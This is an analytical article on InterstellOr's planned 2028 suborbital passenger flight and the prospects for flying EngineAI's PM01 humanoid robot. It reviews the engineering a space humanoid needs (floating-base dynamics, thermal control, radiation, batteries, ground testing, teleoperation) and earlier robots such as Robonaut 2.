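*太空旅游市场初具雏形 2028年亚轨道载人首飞* (吴, 2026), a China Economic Net report from November 2026, listed full-system flights, escape and abort tests, life support and thermal protection as unfinished work. A day later, 金融界's *穿越者宣布太空出行入口12月登陆滴滴 App，推进全复用重型载人往返系统* (2026) gave the same list in its coverage of a conference InterstellOr had held with rocket makers. The only completed capsule test either report mentioned was the drop test ten months earlier.

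The escape system is probably the hardest part. If the rocket fails, the capsule has to get clear of the explosion within seconds. Accelerating at 5 g would take it about 100 metres away in two seconds, but doing that straight up with an 8-tonne craft requires nearly 50 tonnes of thrust. The capsule then has to turn the right way round and open its parachutes, perhaps from a low height and at an awkward angle. By August InterstellOr had tested the thrusters that turn it round and was still working through the other escape tests, according to 千龙网. The thruster test is the only later technical milestone the company has reported in any detail.

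Life support should be easier on such a short trip. In half an hour, six people breathe out about 125 grams of carbon dioxide, which would raise its level in a sealed 21 cubic metre cabin to about 0.3 per cent. Engineers have to worry more about a leak or a fire. Heat is also a smaller problem than for an orbital craft, because CYZ1 would return at about a seventh of orbital speed and heating rises with roughly the cube of speed.

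The small number of planned test flights is a bigger concern. 吴 wrote that a crewed vehicle usually needs dozens of flight tests, sometimes more than a hundred, before it carries people. InterstellOr plans two uncrewed flights. The nearest comparison is New Shepard, the suborbital rocket and capsule built by the American company Blue Origin, which flew 15 times without people before its first crewed flight in July 2021. InterstellOr could add flights if the first two go badly, but then it would miss its planned date.

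### Who would approve a passenger flight

Rules from 2002 require a state licence for a civil launch in China. A passenger capsule also raises the question of who decides whether it is safe for the people inside. In the United States, no one officially decides this. The Federal Aviation Administration protects people on the ground, and passengers sign a statement that they understand the risk.

China seems to be moving towards something stricter. 吴 describes an unnamed Chinese suborbital project that closely resembles CYZ1, and refers to airworthiness certification, the kind of approval an aircraft needs. The project is to prove its escape system, life support and cabin design first, then fly several times without people on a commercial rocket. According to 吴, both the first crewed flight and the certification are still fairly far off.

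The system that would grant this approval is unfinished. The China National Space Administration brought commercial companies into its overall plans in November 2025, and in April 2026 it and the market regulator issued a first set of commercial space standards. The standards cover six fields, including manufacturing, launch and ground facilities, but none is devoted to carrying passengers. Yang An, a professor of economics and management at Beihang University in Beijing, told China Economic Net that the country was gradually learning to supervise such flights through standards, checks on each project and step-by-step testing of each subsystem. Yang thought a stable business would also need flight records, experience handling faults, and insurance.

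InterstellOr's statement that it has official clearance should not carry much weight. Dao Insights called InterstellOr the only private company in China with approval for crewed spaceflight, but apparently on the company's own word. Permission to develop a crewed craft is also different from permission to put people in it, which the company can't yet have because the craft isn't finished.

### How likely is 2028?

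Six days before InterstellOr's drop test, a Chinese competitor, CAS Space, sent a capsule into space and recovered it. CAS Space grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Feng's *SYSU powers key flight test for reusable launch vehicles* reports that the company's Lihong-1 reached about 120 km, and Xinhua's *Commercial recoverable spacecraft completes test flight in China* (2026) reports that the capsule came down by parachute at the Jiuquan launch centre.

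Even so, CAS Space is behind schedule on Lihong-2, the larger craft that could take passengers. SatNews' *CAS Space Delays Maiden Flight of Reusable Lihong-2 Suborbital Rocket to 2027* (2026) reported the delay in September. Lihong-2 is 18 metres long, weighs about 60 tonnes at lift-off and has three company-designed engines. It could carry 3 tonnes of cargo or up to seven people. In China Daily's *Chinese firm plans flight test of reusable spacecraft next year* (2026), Wang Yingcheng, a senior researcher on the project, said the first flight was planned for the first quarter of 2027. The flight will carry only cargo. When that article appeared, the team had finished the wind tunnel tests and was firing the engines on the ground.

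Deep Blue Aerospace, a rocket start-up, was more optimistic and sold two discounted tickets for a suborbital flight planned for 2027. When SpaceNews reported the plan in October 2024, the company had just lost a rocket stage in the last moments of a 179-second hop, and its passenger craft depended on recovering and reusing that kind of rocket several times in 2025. Aviation Week's *China Designates Reusable Spaceplane AT-1B For Commercial Missions* reports that CASC, the state's main space contractor, aims to begin commercial missions with its own reusable suborbital vehicle around 2030, and that these may not carry passengers at first.

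The idea of flying tourists to space is sound. By 吴's count, SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic have flown 136 tourists over the past five years and brought all of them back safely. The Space Review's *Suborbital's descending trajectory* reports that New Shepard flew ten times in less than a year before Blue Origin suspended it for at least two years. Its last flight was on 22 January 2026, the day InterstellOr showed its test cabin in Chengdu.

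New Shepard first carried passengers more than six years after its first test flight, and CYZ1 has yet to make a test flight. InterstellOr has about two years to choose a rocket, finish the escape system, build a capsule that can fly, launch it twice and win approval under rules that are still being developed. A crewed flight in 2028 looks unlikely, and 2030 or later seems more realistic even if the company's funding lasts. An uncrewed flight by the end of 2028 seems more plausible, though InterstellOr would still need to find a rocket quickly.

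### Three minutes, perhaps five

The length of the weightless period depends almost entirely on how far the capsule climbs after the rocket stops pushing. If it coasts upwards through a height h and falls back to where it started, the time is:

time = 2 × √(2h ÷ g)

Here g is the strength of gravity, about 9.6 metres per second squared at these heights. For a craft that coasts from 50 km up to 100 km and back, h is 50,000 metres and the coast lasts about 200 seconds. CYZ1 would start its coast at 70 km, so it would get about 160 seconds from a peak of 100 km and 185 from a peak of 110 km. In the text that Pearlman posted, the company promises three to six minutes. Six minutes would need a peak of about 220 km, slightly above the 200 km that InterstellOr gives as the craft's limit.

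A higher flight would also put much more force on the passengers. In a capsule that drops straight down from 110 km, they would feel a peak load of 5 or 6 g when it meets thick air. From 200 km, the load would be about 10 g. Alan Shepard, a trained test pilot, felt roughly 11 g in 1961 after his Mercury capsule peaked at 187 km. InterstellOr's passenger list includes Li Licheng, an 84-year-old engineer. Tourist flights will probably stay close to 110 km, which would give passengers about three minutes of weightlessness.

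A bigger rocket of the same kind would not make this an orbital flight, because gaining height takes only a small part of the energy an orbit needs.

| Energy needed | Up to 100 km and back | Orbit at 400 km |
|---|---|---|
| To gain height, per kg | 1 MJ | 3.7 MJ |
| To gain sideways speed, per kg | almost none | 29.4 MJ |
| Total, per kg | 1 MJ | 33 MJ |
| Total for a 42 kg PM01 | about 41 MJ | about 1,390 MJ |

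A megajoule (MJ) is a little over a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. The figures leave out the energy needed to lift the fuel, which would widen the gap. With an exhaust speed of 3 km per second, a rocket that has to supply 2 km per second can be about half fuel at lift-off, while one that has to supply 9.4 km per second must be nearly 96 per cent fuel or drop its empty stages on the way. An orbital craft also has to shed far more energy to return, so a successful CYZ1 flight would be little evidence of whether InterstellOr could bring a capsule back from orbit.

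### What PM01 could try in that time

PM01 could record the vibration of the launch and the loads during descent while strapped into its seat. It could also move its arms to measure friction in its joints. On the ground, an arm's motors work against both gravity and friction, and engineers find it hard to separate the two. In free fall, the arm would be effectively weightless, so the motor current during a slow movement would measure friction almost directly. EngineAI could use the result in its simulator, and the robot would only need to make simple movements from its seat.

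A loose robot could attempt more. When it swings an arm or leg, the rest of its body turns the other way, and EngineAI could test whether a policy trained without gravity can use this to turn the robot to face a chosen direction. But a robot drifting at only 5 cm per second crosses a 2-metre cabin in 40 seconds, and the standard PM01 has no hands to hold a rail. The weightlessness also becomes less complete towards the end. Once the capsule has fallen back to 70 km, the thin air decelerates it at a little under 1 per cent of g, enough to send a floating robot a metre across the cabin in about five seconds.

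Everyone would need time to get back into their seats, which would leave about two minutes, enough for perhaps eight attempts of 15 seconds each. If all eight succeeded, the true success rate could still be as low as 70 per cent. EngineAI could gather more data on an aircraft that flies repeated arcs. Each arc gives about 20 seconds of weightlessness, and a typical research flight gives some ten minutes in total. Engineers on board could restart the robot when it fails.

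A flight in a pressurised cabin would not show EngineAI how well the robot's motors and computer work without air to carry away their heat, or whether its lubricants evaporate in a vacuum. A craft in low orbit passes between sunlight and shadow about every 90 minutes, so a robot on its hull would heat up and cool down about 16 times a day. CYZ1 would land before one such cycle was complete. Three minutes is also too short to show how the joints wear over months.

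The battery could also limit the experiments. Airlines generally don't let passengers carry lithium batteries above 160 watt-hours, and PM01's holds about three times as much. InterstellOr might well insist that it be disconnected or removed for the flight, which would rule out every experiment that needs the motors.

An uncrewed test flight would avoid most of these problems. The robot could float free with its power on, and no one would be hurt if it hit a wall or caught fire. It might also get a longer coast, since there would be no passengers to protect from 10 g on the descent. Yet none of the reports on the capsule from August or November 2026 lists PM01 on an uncrewed flight. If the companies care more about data than photographs, they should put it on one.

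A Chinese company could put a robot in suborbital space well before PM01 flies. Wang told China Daily that Lihong-2's first flight in early 2027 would carry "intelligent robots" among its experiments. He didn't say what kind, and they may not be humanoid.

### CYZ2 and the way to orbit

PM01 would need an orbital craft to do the jobs that EngineAI wrote about in January, and InterstellOr's orbital craft, CYZ2, exists only as early research. When InterstellOr raised new money in August 2026, most of its stated plans for the funds concerned CYZ1 and its flight tests, though they also included preliminary studies of CYZ2, according to IT之家's *加码商业载人航天国产可复用天地往返体系，穿越者完成 Pre-A+ 轮融资* (2026).

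The design also seems to have become more ambitious. In January InterstellOr compared its plans to Dragon, the capsule that SpaceX launches on top of a separate rocket. By August it was describing CYZ2 as a recoverable second stage, and in November it named SpaceX's Starship as the model. Starship's upper part is both a spacecraft and the rocket's second stage, so it has to carry its own large engines and fuel tanks into orbit and bring them back through the atmosphere fit to fly again. InterstellOr buys its rockets from other companies, so it would in effect have to start building a rocket stage itself or find a partner to do so.

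Lei told 投中网 that China had not yet achieved this kind of return from orbit. She said SpaceX recovered its first booster in 2015 but did not recover a Starship second stage until 2026. She aims to fly a crew on CYZ2 in about 2032, which gives her company six years, and it hasn't yet flown anything. Liu Yuzhang, who founded the Chinese industry site Taibo (泰伯网), told China Economic Net that commercial orbital passenger flights in China might begin around 2035.

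Even if CYZ2 reaches orbit, it might not take PM01 to a station that needs repairs. InterstellOr's text lists space hotels and other business complexes as possible docking sites but doesn't mention Tiangong, China's existing station. The operator of any station would also have to agree to let a new robot climb on its hull.

A cargo craft could get PM01 to orbit sooner than a crewed spacecraft, since the robot doesn't need a seat, air or a craft safe enough for people. CAS Space plans to fly its Lihong-3 cargo craft for the first time in 2028. It is meant to carry at least 300 kg of experiments and provide up to a year of microgravity. PM01 weighs 42 kg, well within that limit, though it might not fit in the available space. Lihong-3 is intended for making materials and medicines, and EngineAI has announced no agreement with CAS Space.

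## What engineering research says a humanoid needs in order to work in space

A humanoid in space lacks much of what helps a robot on Earth, such as a floor to stand on and air to cool its motors. *Review of Humanoid Robotic Astronauts for Space Missions*, published by Fang, Zhang and colleagues in May 2026, concludes that such machines are not simple extensions of humanoids built for the ground. It groups them by whether they work inside a spacecraft, outside one, or on the surface of the Moon or a planet. EngineAI's January announcement did not distinguish between these settings, which need quite different robots.

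### Inside, outside and on the Moon

A pressurised cabin is the easiest place in space for a humanoid to work. It has air, a steady temperature and a hull that blocks some radiation, so many ordinary parts will run there. But the robot floats, and it shares a small space with people. *Taikobot* (2022), a design study from China's National University of Defense Technology and Zhejiang University, describes a 25 kg humanoid for this setting. It would patrol, take stock, fetch tools for the crew and look after the station between crewed visits.

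Outside a spacecraft, the robot has to withstand vacuum and the temperature swings of each orbit, and it may drift away for good if it lets go. Anything it drops is also a danger. In *Robonaut 2 on the International Space Station*, a paper on the humanoid NASA built for the station, Ahlstrom, Diftler and colleagues pointed out that loose tools can hit the solar arrays.

PM01 could stand and walk on the Moon, where it would weigh about 68 newtons, a sixth of its weight on Earth, so its training on Earth would be more useful there than in orbit. But it would have to walk slowly. A walking body swings over its planted foot like an upside-down pendulum, and the speed at which that foot lifts off the ground increases with the square root of gravity. A robot that can walk at 1.8 metres per second on Earth would start to hop at about 0.7 metres per second on the Moon. PM01's feet would also grip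 less, because friction falls with weight.

The rest of the lunar environment is harsher than orbit. Abrasive dust gets into joints and connectors, and NASA engineers plan to protect astronauts' quick-release connectors by blowing cold gas through them. Night lasts about two weeks. Even a 20-watt heater would use 7 kilowatt-hours in that time, about as much energy as fifteen PM01 batteries hold.

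### A body with nothing to stand on

When a robot standing on a floor swings its arm, the floor keeps the rest of it still. A floating robot turns the other way, because nothing outside it has pushed and its total spin has to stay at zero. Engineers call this a floating base. If the arm and the rest of the body turn about the same axis, then:

turn of the body = −(arm inertia ÷ total inertia) × turn of the arm relative to the body

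Moment of inertia measures how hard it is to make something spin. A small humanoid might plausibly have an arm with a moment of inertia of 0.3 kg·m² and a body with 3 kg·m², though EngineAI hasn't published PM01's figures. If such a robot swung its arm forward by 90 degrees while floating, its body would turn back by 0.3 ÷ 3.3 × 90, or about 8 degrees, so the arm would move only 82 degrees relative to the cabin. A hand reaching for a switch 70 cm away would miss it by about 10 cm.

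A real arm hangs from a shoulder, so moving it also pushes the body sideways, and all the other joints add their own effects. A controller can calculate these effects and adjust its aim if it has accurate values for the robot's masses. It can also use arm movements to turn the body deliberately. For example, the robot could swing its straight arm forward, bend the elbow until the arm's inertia falls to 0.1 kg·m², and swing it back. The forward swing turns the body 8 degrees and the return swing undoes only 3, so each cycle leaves the body turned by about 5 degrees. A full turn would take about seventy cycles with one arm, and fewer if the robot also used its legs.

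Touching objects disturbs a floating robot more than waving its arms does. If a 42 kg robot presses a button with 10 newtons for half a second, it drifts backwards at 12 cm per second. If it tightens a screw with a torque of 2 newton-metres, it is spinning at 35 degrees per second after one second. Astronauts prevent this by hooking their feet under a rail, and a robot has to do something similar before it can do much useful work.

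The softness of the grip also matters. Su, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *A Dexterous and Compliant Gripper With Soft Hydraulic Actuation for Microgravity Manipulation*, fitted a flexible two-fingered gripper to a simulated Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot about 30 cm wide that flies around the International Space Station using electric fans. In the simulation, the robot could pan and tilt as commanded while holding a handrail, with less unwanted movement in other directions than with its existing claw. They also tested the real gripper, but only on Earth.

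### Moving from one handhold to the next

The Taikobot designers copied the way astronauts move about a cabin. The robot pushes off a wall, floats across, and catches a handrail or brakes against the far side. Between contacts its centre of mass travels in a straight line at constant speed, so the push largely determines where it arrives. A 2-degree error in the direction of the push makes it miss by 14 cm after 4 metres. To avoid spinning on arrival, the robot lines up its outstretched hand with its centre of mass and its direction of travel, so that the braking force passes through the middle of its body.

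In simulation, Taikobot pushed off for 0.4 seconds, travelled at up to 1 metre per second, and stopped within 0.2 seconds when moving at 0.8 metres per second. Its joints needed less than 20 newton-metres, about a seventh of what PM01's larger motors can produce. PM01 is so much stronger, and heavier, than a cabin robot needs to be that it would be costlier to launch and more dangerous to bump into. The designers tested Taikobot's flying only in simulation, which is an obvious weakness. Their physical prototype handed over hammers and carried packages in a mock-up, but it moved on wheels.

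Pushing off and floating is too risky outside a station, because a robot that misses its target may be unable to get back. Instead, it would climb, holding on with one limb while moving another. Fang and colleagues list this intermittent contact among the main differences from work on the ground, because the forces on the robot change every time it grips or lets go.

On Earth, engineers can often judge a walking robot's balance by checking that its weight stays over its feet. Moon, Kim and Yim (2026), in *Gait-Level Motion Design and Evaluation Framework for Grasp-Based Dynamic Locomotion in Microgravity*, replace that check with a condition on the grips:

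load from the robot's own motion + load from bumps and cargo ≤ what the current grips can hold

Each load has six parts, three for force and three for twisting, and the grips have to resist them all at once. If they can't, the robot can find better handholds or move more gently. Moon and colleagues simulated two four-legged robots crossing 5 metres of scattered anchor points with grippers that could pull with up to 130 newtons. They limited how long the robots held on with only two grips, because two grips of that kind cannot resist every combination of force and twist. PM01 would need 168 newtons just to stop from 0.8 metres per second in the 0.2 seconds that Taikobot took.

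A humanoid climbing with two legs often has only one attached, so the foot on that leg has to resist twisting in every direction. To handle this, NASA gave Robonaut 2 a pair of legs unlike a person's. Each is about 1.2 metres long, has seven joints, and ends in a clamp with two jaws shaped to fit the space station's handrails. A linkage locks the jaws so they stay shut with the motor off, and an astronaut can open them by hand if the mechanism fails. Cameras in the clamp help the robot find the next rail.

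Ahlstrom and colleagues explain that the space station's handrails have load limits, which a large robot swinging from one clamp could exceed. On Robonaut 2, a sensor above each clamp measures force and twist, and shuts the robot down at a threshold. The robot's computer also continuously calculates its total momentum and stops every motor if that gets too high. PM01 would need similar limits, although at 42 kg it would put far less strain on a rail than Robonaut 2, which weighs about 220 kg.

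### Heat with no air to carry it

On Earth, air warmed by a motor rises and cooler air replaces it. In a weightless cabin, the warm air stays around the motor unless a fan moves it. *Thermal Design of Astrobee Perching Arm*, a NASA study of the robot's actuators, reports that the motors can overheat when something holds them still, and the arm's surfaces also have to stay cool enough not to burn the crew. Robonaut 2 also had trouble with heat. In March 2012 an astronaut fitted heat sinks to its forearms so that it could run for longer, according to a photo caption on Google Arts & Culture (2012).

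In vacuum the robot can lose heat only by radiating it or conducting it into whatever it is holding. The power a surface radiates is:

power per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

Emissivity runs from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for a perfect radiator. At 320 kelvin (47 °C), a surface with an emissivity of 0.85 radiates about 500 watts per square metre. A robot with 200 watts of waste heat therefore needs about 0.4 square metres of radiator with a clear view of space. PM01 draws about 250 watts on average, so it would need about half a square metre. It might draw less in orbit, where its legs wouldn't have to hold it up.

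Sunlight makes it harder to shed heat. Direct sun can deliver 1,414 watts per square metre, and a surface that absorbs a quarter of that takes in about 350. Its net heat loss is then only 150 watts per square metre, so shedding the same 200 watts would take 1.3 square metres, roughly the skin area of a person PM01's size. Designers use mirrored coatings that reflect most of the sunlight and still radiate heat well.

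*Thermal Design of the CAESAR Multi-Degree-of-Freedom Robotic Arm for On-Orbit Servicing* (Bayer, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of thermal control in a space robot. The German Aerospace Center is building CAESAR, a 3-metre arm with seven joints, for a satellite repair demonstration. Ten layers of insulation cover most of the arm, and mirrored windows over the electronics let heat out. Heaters keep it warm in shadow, because the grease in its gearboxes thickens in the cold and the joints need to be above −20 °C to move freely.

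The joints also conduct heat poorly. In a vacuum chamber, the German team found that a single thin bearing passed only about 0.2 watts for each degree of temperature difference, so moving 10 watts across it would take a difference of around 50 degrees. Heat from a motor in the wrist therefore can't easily flow up the arm to a radiator on the back. When the simulated arm folded up so that its radiators faced each other, one segment came within about 0.2 degrees of its temperature limit, while every segment of the outstretched arm had a margin of about 3.5 degrees or more.

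This would probably be a bigger problem for a humanoid than for CAESAR. A humanoid has more joints packed into a smaller body, and it works with its arms in front of its chest, where they block each other's view of space.

### Radiation, fire and the ride up

A charged particle passing through a chip can flip a bit in its memory or trigger a short circuit that destroys the chip, and the accumulated radiation dose slowly degrades the transistors. For Robonaut 2's legs, NASA chose processors that run each instruction on two cores and compare the results. Engineers then tested all the legs' electrical parts under radiation to check that any fault would be detectable, harmless and temporary.

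The powerful chips that run modern AI are harder to protect. Van der Hoeven reports in *Humanoids in Orbit* that Thomas Krueger, who leads the Human Robot Interaction Lab at the European Space Agency (ESA), considers them unsuitable for space and suggested keeping the heavy computing on a shielded machine inside a spacecraft. Krueger's warning seems too strong for a cabin in low orbit, where astronauts have used ordinary laptops for decades and a robot can usually restart after a fault. Outside the hull, a computer crash at the wrong moment could open a gripper. PM01's education edition relies on a commercial NVIDIA computer, so EngineAI would have to shield it, duplicate it or do without it.

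Batteries are what most worries people who share a cabin with a robot. A damaged lithium cell can heat itself until it burns and ignites the cells around it. Robonaut 2's battery pack, sized for a typical spacewalk, had 300 cells and held 5.79 kilowatt-hours, about twelve times as much as PM01's. Circuits monitored voltages and temperatures throughout the pack, and at least three independent mechanisms guarded against each hazard. EngineAI has not described PM01's battery protection in comparable detail.

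The stretchy Lycra at Robonaut 2's shoulders and elbows burned too easily for a spacecraft. NASA's safety reviewers accepted it while the robot stayed in one place and was stored in a fireproof bag after use. They set stricter requirements for a robot that moved around, and the engineers found a fire-resistant fabric to replace the Lycra. The engineers also had to check most non-metallic materials for fumes. The soft padding that protected PM01 in the Singapore fall tests would have to pass the same kinds of test.

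NASA also assumed that the robot would sometimes hit someone. Force sensors in the shoulders and separate measurements in the joints could each detect a collision, so if one failed, the other would still work. The safety computers were in the robot's chest and kept working even if its data link dropped. If the robot blocked a hatch in an emergency, an astronaut could bump it to cut the motor power and then push it aside, because its legs had no brakes.

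The robot must first survive launch. Vibration can loosen screws, crack solder and damage the fine teeth of gearboxes, so engineers normally test flight hardware on a shaking table beforehand. NASA packed Robonaut 2 carefully for the trip, then ran six checks of its computers, sensors and joints before allowing large movements. EngineAI can't yet reproduce PM01's launch conditions exactly, because InterstellOr has not chosen a rocket.

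### Testing weightlessness on the ground

No single test on the ground reproduces all the conditions of space, so engineers combine several. In the simplest, a robot glides over a very flat floor on a thin film of air. NASA's Ames Research Center floats its Astrobee robot this way on a granite table 2 metres square. The robot can slide in two directions and spin about one axis, which covers three of the six ways it can move in orbit. EngineAI could lay PM01 on its side on an air-cushioned sled and measure how far an arm swing turns the body, but only for movements parallel to the floor.

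A suspension rig lets a robot move in three dimensions. NASA's *ISS Mobility Upgrade* shows Robonaut 2 walking through a mock-up of the station while hanging from a rig called ARGOS, which follows the robot and carries its weight. This is a good way to practise finding and gripping handrails. But the rig supports only the body, so gravity still pulls on the unsupported arms and legs, and the cables can steady a robot that would tumble without them.

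Aircraft that fly in arcs provide real but brief weightlessness. TUM's *Collaborative robot algorithms in weightlessness evaluated* describes using these flights to compare a robot's behaviour with and without gravity. The weightlessness is imperfect, with a remaining acceleration of up to 0.02 g in either direction. If sustained, 0.02 g would make a free-floating robot drift about 2.5 metres across the aircraft in five seconds. The robot is also subjected to 1.8 g before and after each arc. Even so, Popular Science's *Watch a tripod robot test its asteroid leaping skills* reports that SpaceHopper, a three-legged robot, managed to manoeuvre on one of these flights.

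Simulation is cheap and has no time limit. *SmallSatSim* (Schwartz, Hansson and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for training and testing robot control in weightlessness, with many randomly varied worlds running in parallel. Simulators should be most reliable when a robot floats freely, because the physics is simple. They are less reliable when a hand touches a rail, because the result depends on friction, flexing and tiny misalignments. Moon and colleagues, for example, modelled their grippers as idealised sticky spheres.

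Fang and colleagues want developers to combine these methods into a standard sequence that starts with simulation and ground rigs, moves on to short periods of microgravity and trials with people, and ends with a demonstration on a real mission. A CYZ1 flight, with about three minutes of weightlessness, would come in the middle.

### Who decides when the signal is late?

A person on Earth could steer the robot by wearing sensors and watching through its cameras. This avoids the hard problem of making the robot understand its work, but signal delay makes it difficult to control. Krueger puts the delay to the International Space Station at under a second, while *Robotics is the future of space labour* (Palmer, 2026) gives more than 1.5 seconds. Both figures could be right for different links. A signal relayed by a satellite in high orbit needs about half a second to go up and back at the speed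 of light, and equipment along the way adds more. Palmer expects newer laser links to cut the delay to tens of milliseconds, but he has a commercial interest in this claim because he co-founded Icarus Robotics, which plans to run robots in orbit from Earth.

A signal takes at least 2.6 seconds or so to travel to the Moon and back. In that time, a robot hand moving at 10 cm per second would travel 26 cm before an operator on Earth could see a mistake and stop the hand. Operators can move the robot a little at a time and wait to see the result, but a repair then takes hours. For Mars, the delay can reach 40 minutes, which makes steering by hand unworkable.

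Krueger favours letting the robot handle what it can and having a person take over when it gets stuck. Recordings of those interventions can then be used for training, so the robot should need less help over time. Fang and colleagues add that the handover has to be explicit, because if the robot's software has passed control to a person who believes the robot still has it, neither is monitoring the gripper.

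Two experiments with Astrobee in 2025 tested how much of this control a neural network could take over. In February, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone used one to speed up route planning (*Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, 2025). A conventional planner starts with a rough guess, usually a straight line, and improves it step by step until the route avoids obstacles and stays within the robot's limits. Their network, trained on about 13,000 solved examples, supplied a better first guess. The planner then needed 60 per cent fewer steps for routes that involved rotation, and 50 per cent fewer for routes around obstacles similar to those in training. Because the planner still enforced the safety limits, a poor guess should slow the planning but not cause a crash.

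In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025), Chapin, Stewart and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory let a neural network directly choose the forces and torques that moved the robot. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator without gravity, varying the targets and, in some runs, the robot's mass. On 27 May the network flew Astrobee for about seven minutes and attempted eight manoeuvres. The first docking failed, perhaps because the robot's estimate of its position was wrong. The onboard software detected the error and switched to the ordinary controller, which held Astrobee still. An operator then ordered another attempt, and the robot docked successfully even though the link to the ground had dropped out.

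In a simulated undocking, the learned controller overshot slightly and turned more than it should have, while the ordinary controller finished closer to the target. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) reports that the undocking on the station fell short of the intended half-metre but stayed within the accepted error. The advantage of learning is faster preparation. Chapin and colleagues say a new behaviour could be ready in minutes to hours, whereas an expert can take hours or days to plan and check a single operation for a two-armed satellite-repair robot.

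These results should encourage EngineAI, because PM01 learns its movements by much the same method and a policy trained without gravity has now worked in orbit. But Astrobee is a rigid cube with fans, and its network only had to output three forces and three torques. PM01 has 23 joints and no fans, so it would have to push on its surroundings to move around. Nobody can yet prove mathematically that a learned controller will always work as intended, which is why both experiments kept conventional software as a backup. PM01 would need an equivalent, but it is harder to guarantee that a humanoid will hold still when it has just let go of a rail.

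### Does it have to look like a person?

The best argument for a humanoid is still that it would fit a station built for people, and altering the station in orbit would be expensive. Fang and colleagues consider humanoids especially relevant for this reason. Kimberly Hambuchen, a senior robotics engineer at NASA, told NASA Spinoff that Robonaut 2 never reached its goal of working outside the station, but that its form could fit into whatever NASA built for humans. Krueger agrees about stations but not about building sites. He said ten humanoids with shovels could dig a canal, but an autonomous excavator would be smarter.

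Robot arms already do much of the heavy work outside the International Space Station. One large arm moves visiting spacecraft, and a smaller two-armed machine, the Special Purpose Dexterous Manipulator, services equipment with fittings made for robots. Neither has to balance or climb like a person, and both draw power from the station. When Ahlstrom and colleagues wrote, in about 2013, no robot there had approval to help with jobs that only spacewalkers did. The researchers hoped Robonaut would set up and clear away work sites, saving astronauts up to 90 minutes at each end of a task.

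Inside a space station, the simpler alternative to a humanoid is a flying robot with arms. Icarus Robotics plans to test a two-armed one called Joy on the ISS in 2027 (Wessling, 2026, *Icarus Robotics to test its free-flying robot in the ISS with Voyager*). Joy moves using fans, so it doesn't need legs or handrails to get around, but the fans don't work in a vacuum and can resist only a gentle push. For jobs that need more force, it would still have to hold on with one hand.

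Whether a space robot should have human-like arms and hands depends largely on whether designers can still change the workplace. They make sense on an existing station, but on a new station or a lunar base, it may be cheaper to fit robot-friendly handles from the start. *NASA Equips Astronauts, Industry with Robotic Intelligence* (Carroll, 2026) says robots could take over routine tasks on the Moon to give crews more time for science, and its picture shows a single arm lifting a bag through a hatch.

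Legs are the hardest part of a human shape to justify in orbit. Robonaut 2 and Taikobot both have human-like arms and five-fingered hands, but their designers abandoned walking legs. PM01 has excellent walking legs but no listed hands.

### What EngineAI would have to change

The table lists the main changes PM01 would need in each place. These changes are inferences from the robots above, since EngineAI has not published a space design.

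| | Inside a cabin | Outside a station | On the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | Hands, and ideally two more joints per arm | The same, with tethers for every tool | Hands with seals against dust |
| Legs | Feet that hook or clamp; weaker motors would do | Clamps that stay locked without power | Walking legs, with sealed joints and new feet |
| Control | New training without gravity; strict force limits near people | The same, plus a safe response to a failed grip | Retraining for one-sixth gravity; less reliance on an operator |
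| Heat | Fans or heat sinks on the motors | Radiators, insulation, heaters and vacuum grease | The same, plus power to survive the night |
| Electronics | Fault detection and safe restart | Radiation-tested parts and backups | Radiation-tested parts and backups |
| Battery | Independent cut-offs and fire tests | Several times the capacity, or recharging outside | Charging from a base or solar panels |

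The cabin version looks achievable because EngineAI can buy hands and already knows how to train the controller, and NASA has published many of the safety measures. The company would still have to persuade a station's operator that the robot was safe, which, judging by Robonaut 2's reviews, could take longer than building it.

A version of PM01 built to work outside a space station would share little with the current robot beyond its general shape and the software used to train it. EngineAI would have to replace or requalify the motors, bearings, grease, battery and computer, and remove the legs. It might do better to start with a new upper body on a pair of climbing limbs. On the Moon, PM01's ability to walk would be useful, but keeping the robot warm and free of dust would probably take more work than teaching it to walk there.

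## What earlier humanoid robots did in space

At least three humanoid robots had reached orbit before EngineAI announced its plan. NASA's Robonaut 2 stayed on the International Space Station for seven years, Japan's small talking robot Kirobo for eighteen months, and Russia's Skybot F-850 for less than two weeks. None of them worked outside the station. India has built a half-humanoid called Vyommitra, which had not yet flown as of late November 2026.

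### Robonaut 2: seven years aboard, three in working order

NASA and General Motors started work on Robonaut 2 in 2007. They wanted a machine that could use people's tools, share their workspace safely and do useful jobs. Rogers, the project's deputy manager, recounts in *Robonaut's Return to ISS* (2019) that the space station programme then decided to send it up on a shuttle. Engineers took five months to convert the laboratory robot for use inside the station.

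The head, torso and arms arrived in February 2011. NASA switched the robot on that August, and it first moved in October. It stood on a fixed base in front of a practice board, where it pressed buttons, flipped switches and turned knobs, using cameras to find them and force sensors to guide its hands. It also cleaned a handrail, took readings with an air-flow meter and handled a scanner that reads inventory tags by radio. According to NASA, ground controllers and astronauts also had it practise on space blankets and other flexible materials, as preparation for spacewalks. An astronaut operating it remotely used it to catch an object floating through the cabin.

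These tasks are much closer to repair work than anything PM01 has shown in public. But Rogers lists them as successes without saying how many attempts they took or how long each one lasted, so it's hard to say whether the robot would have saved the crew any work.

Safety rules slowed Robonaut 2 down. It was the first robot to work inside a spacecraft without a cage, and NASA set its safety limits very conservatively. The safety software strained the robot's processors and often raised false alarms, and engineers needed a review panel's approval to change the limits. Rogers thinks this was the right way to begin, though it held back the robot's performance.

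NASA later limited the robot's momentum instead of its speed, which makes sense because a speed limit is the same for a light hand and a heavy torso. A 3 kg arm moving at 1 metre per second has less momentum than a 42 kg PM01 drifting at 10 cm per second. Under a momentum limit, the arm could move fast enough to be useful while the body stayed slow. The engineers also made the robot pause before it cut power to its motors, so a brief false reading no longer had to end the session.

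Testing on the ground did not fully prepare the team either. They ran into communication problems in orbit and found subtle differences between the flight robot and the one used for certification. EngineAI might do better because it makes PM01 in a factory and could keep several nearly identical robots on the ground, though each part it changed on the flight model would reduce that advantage.

### The missing wire

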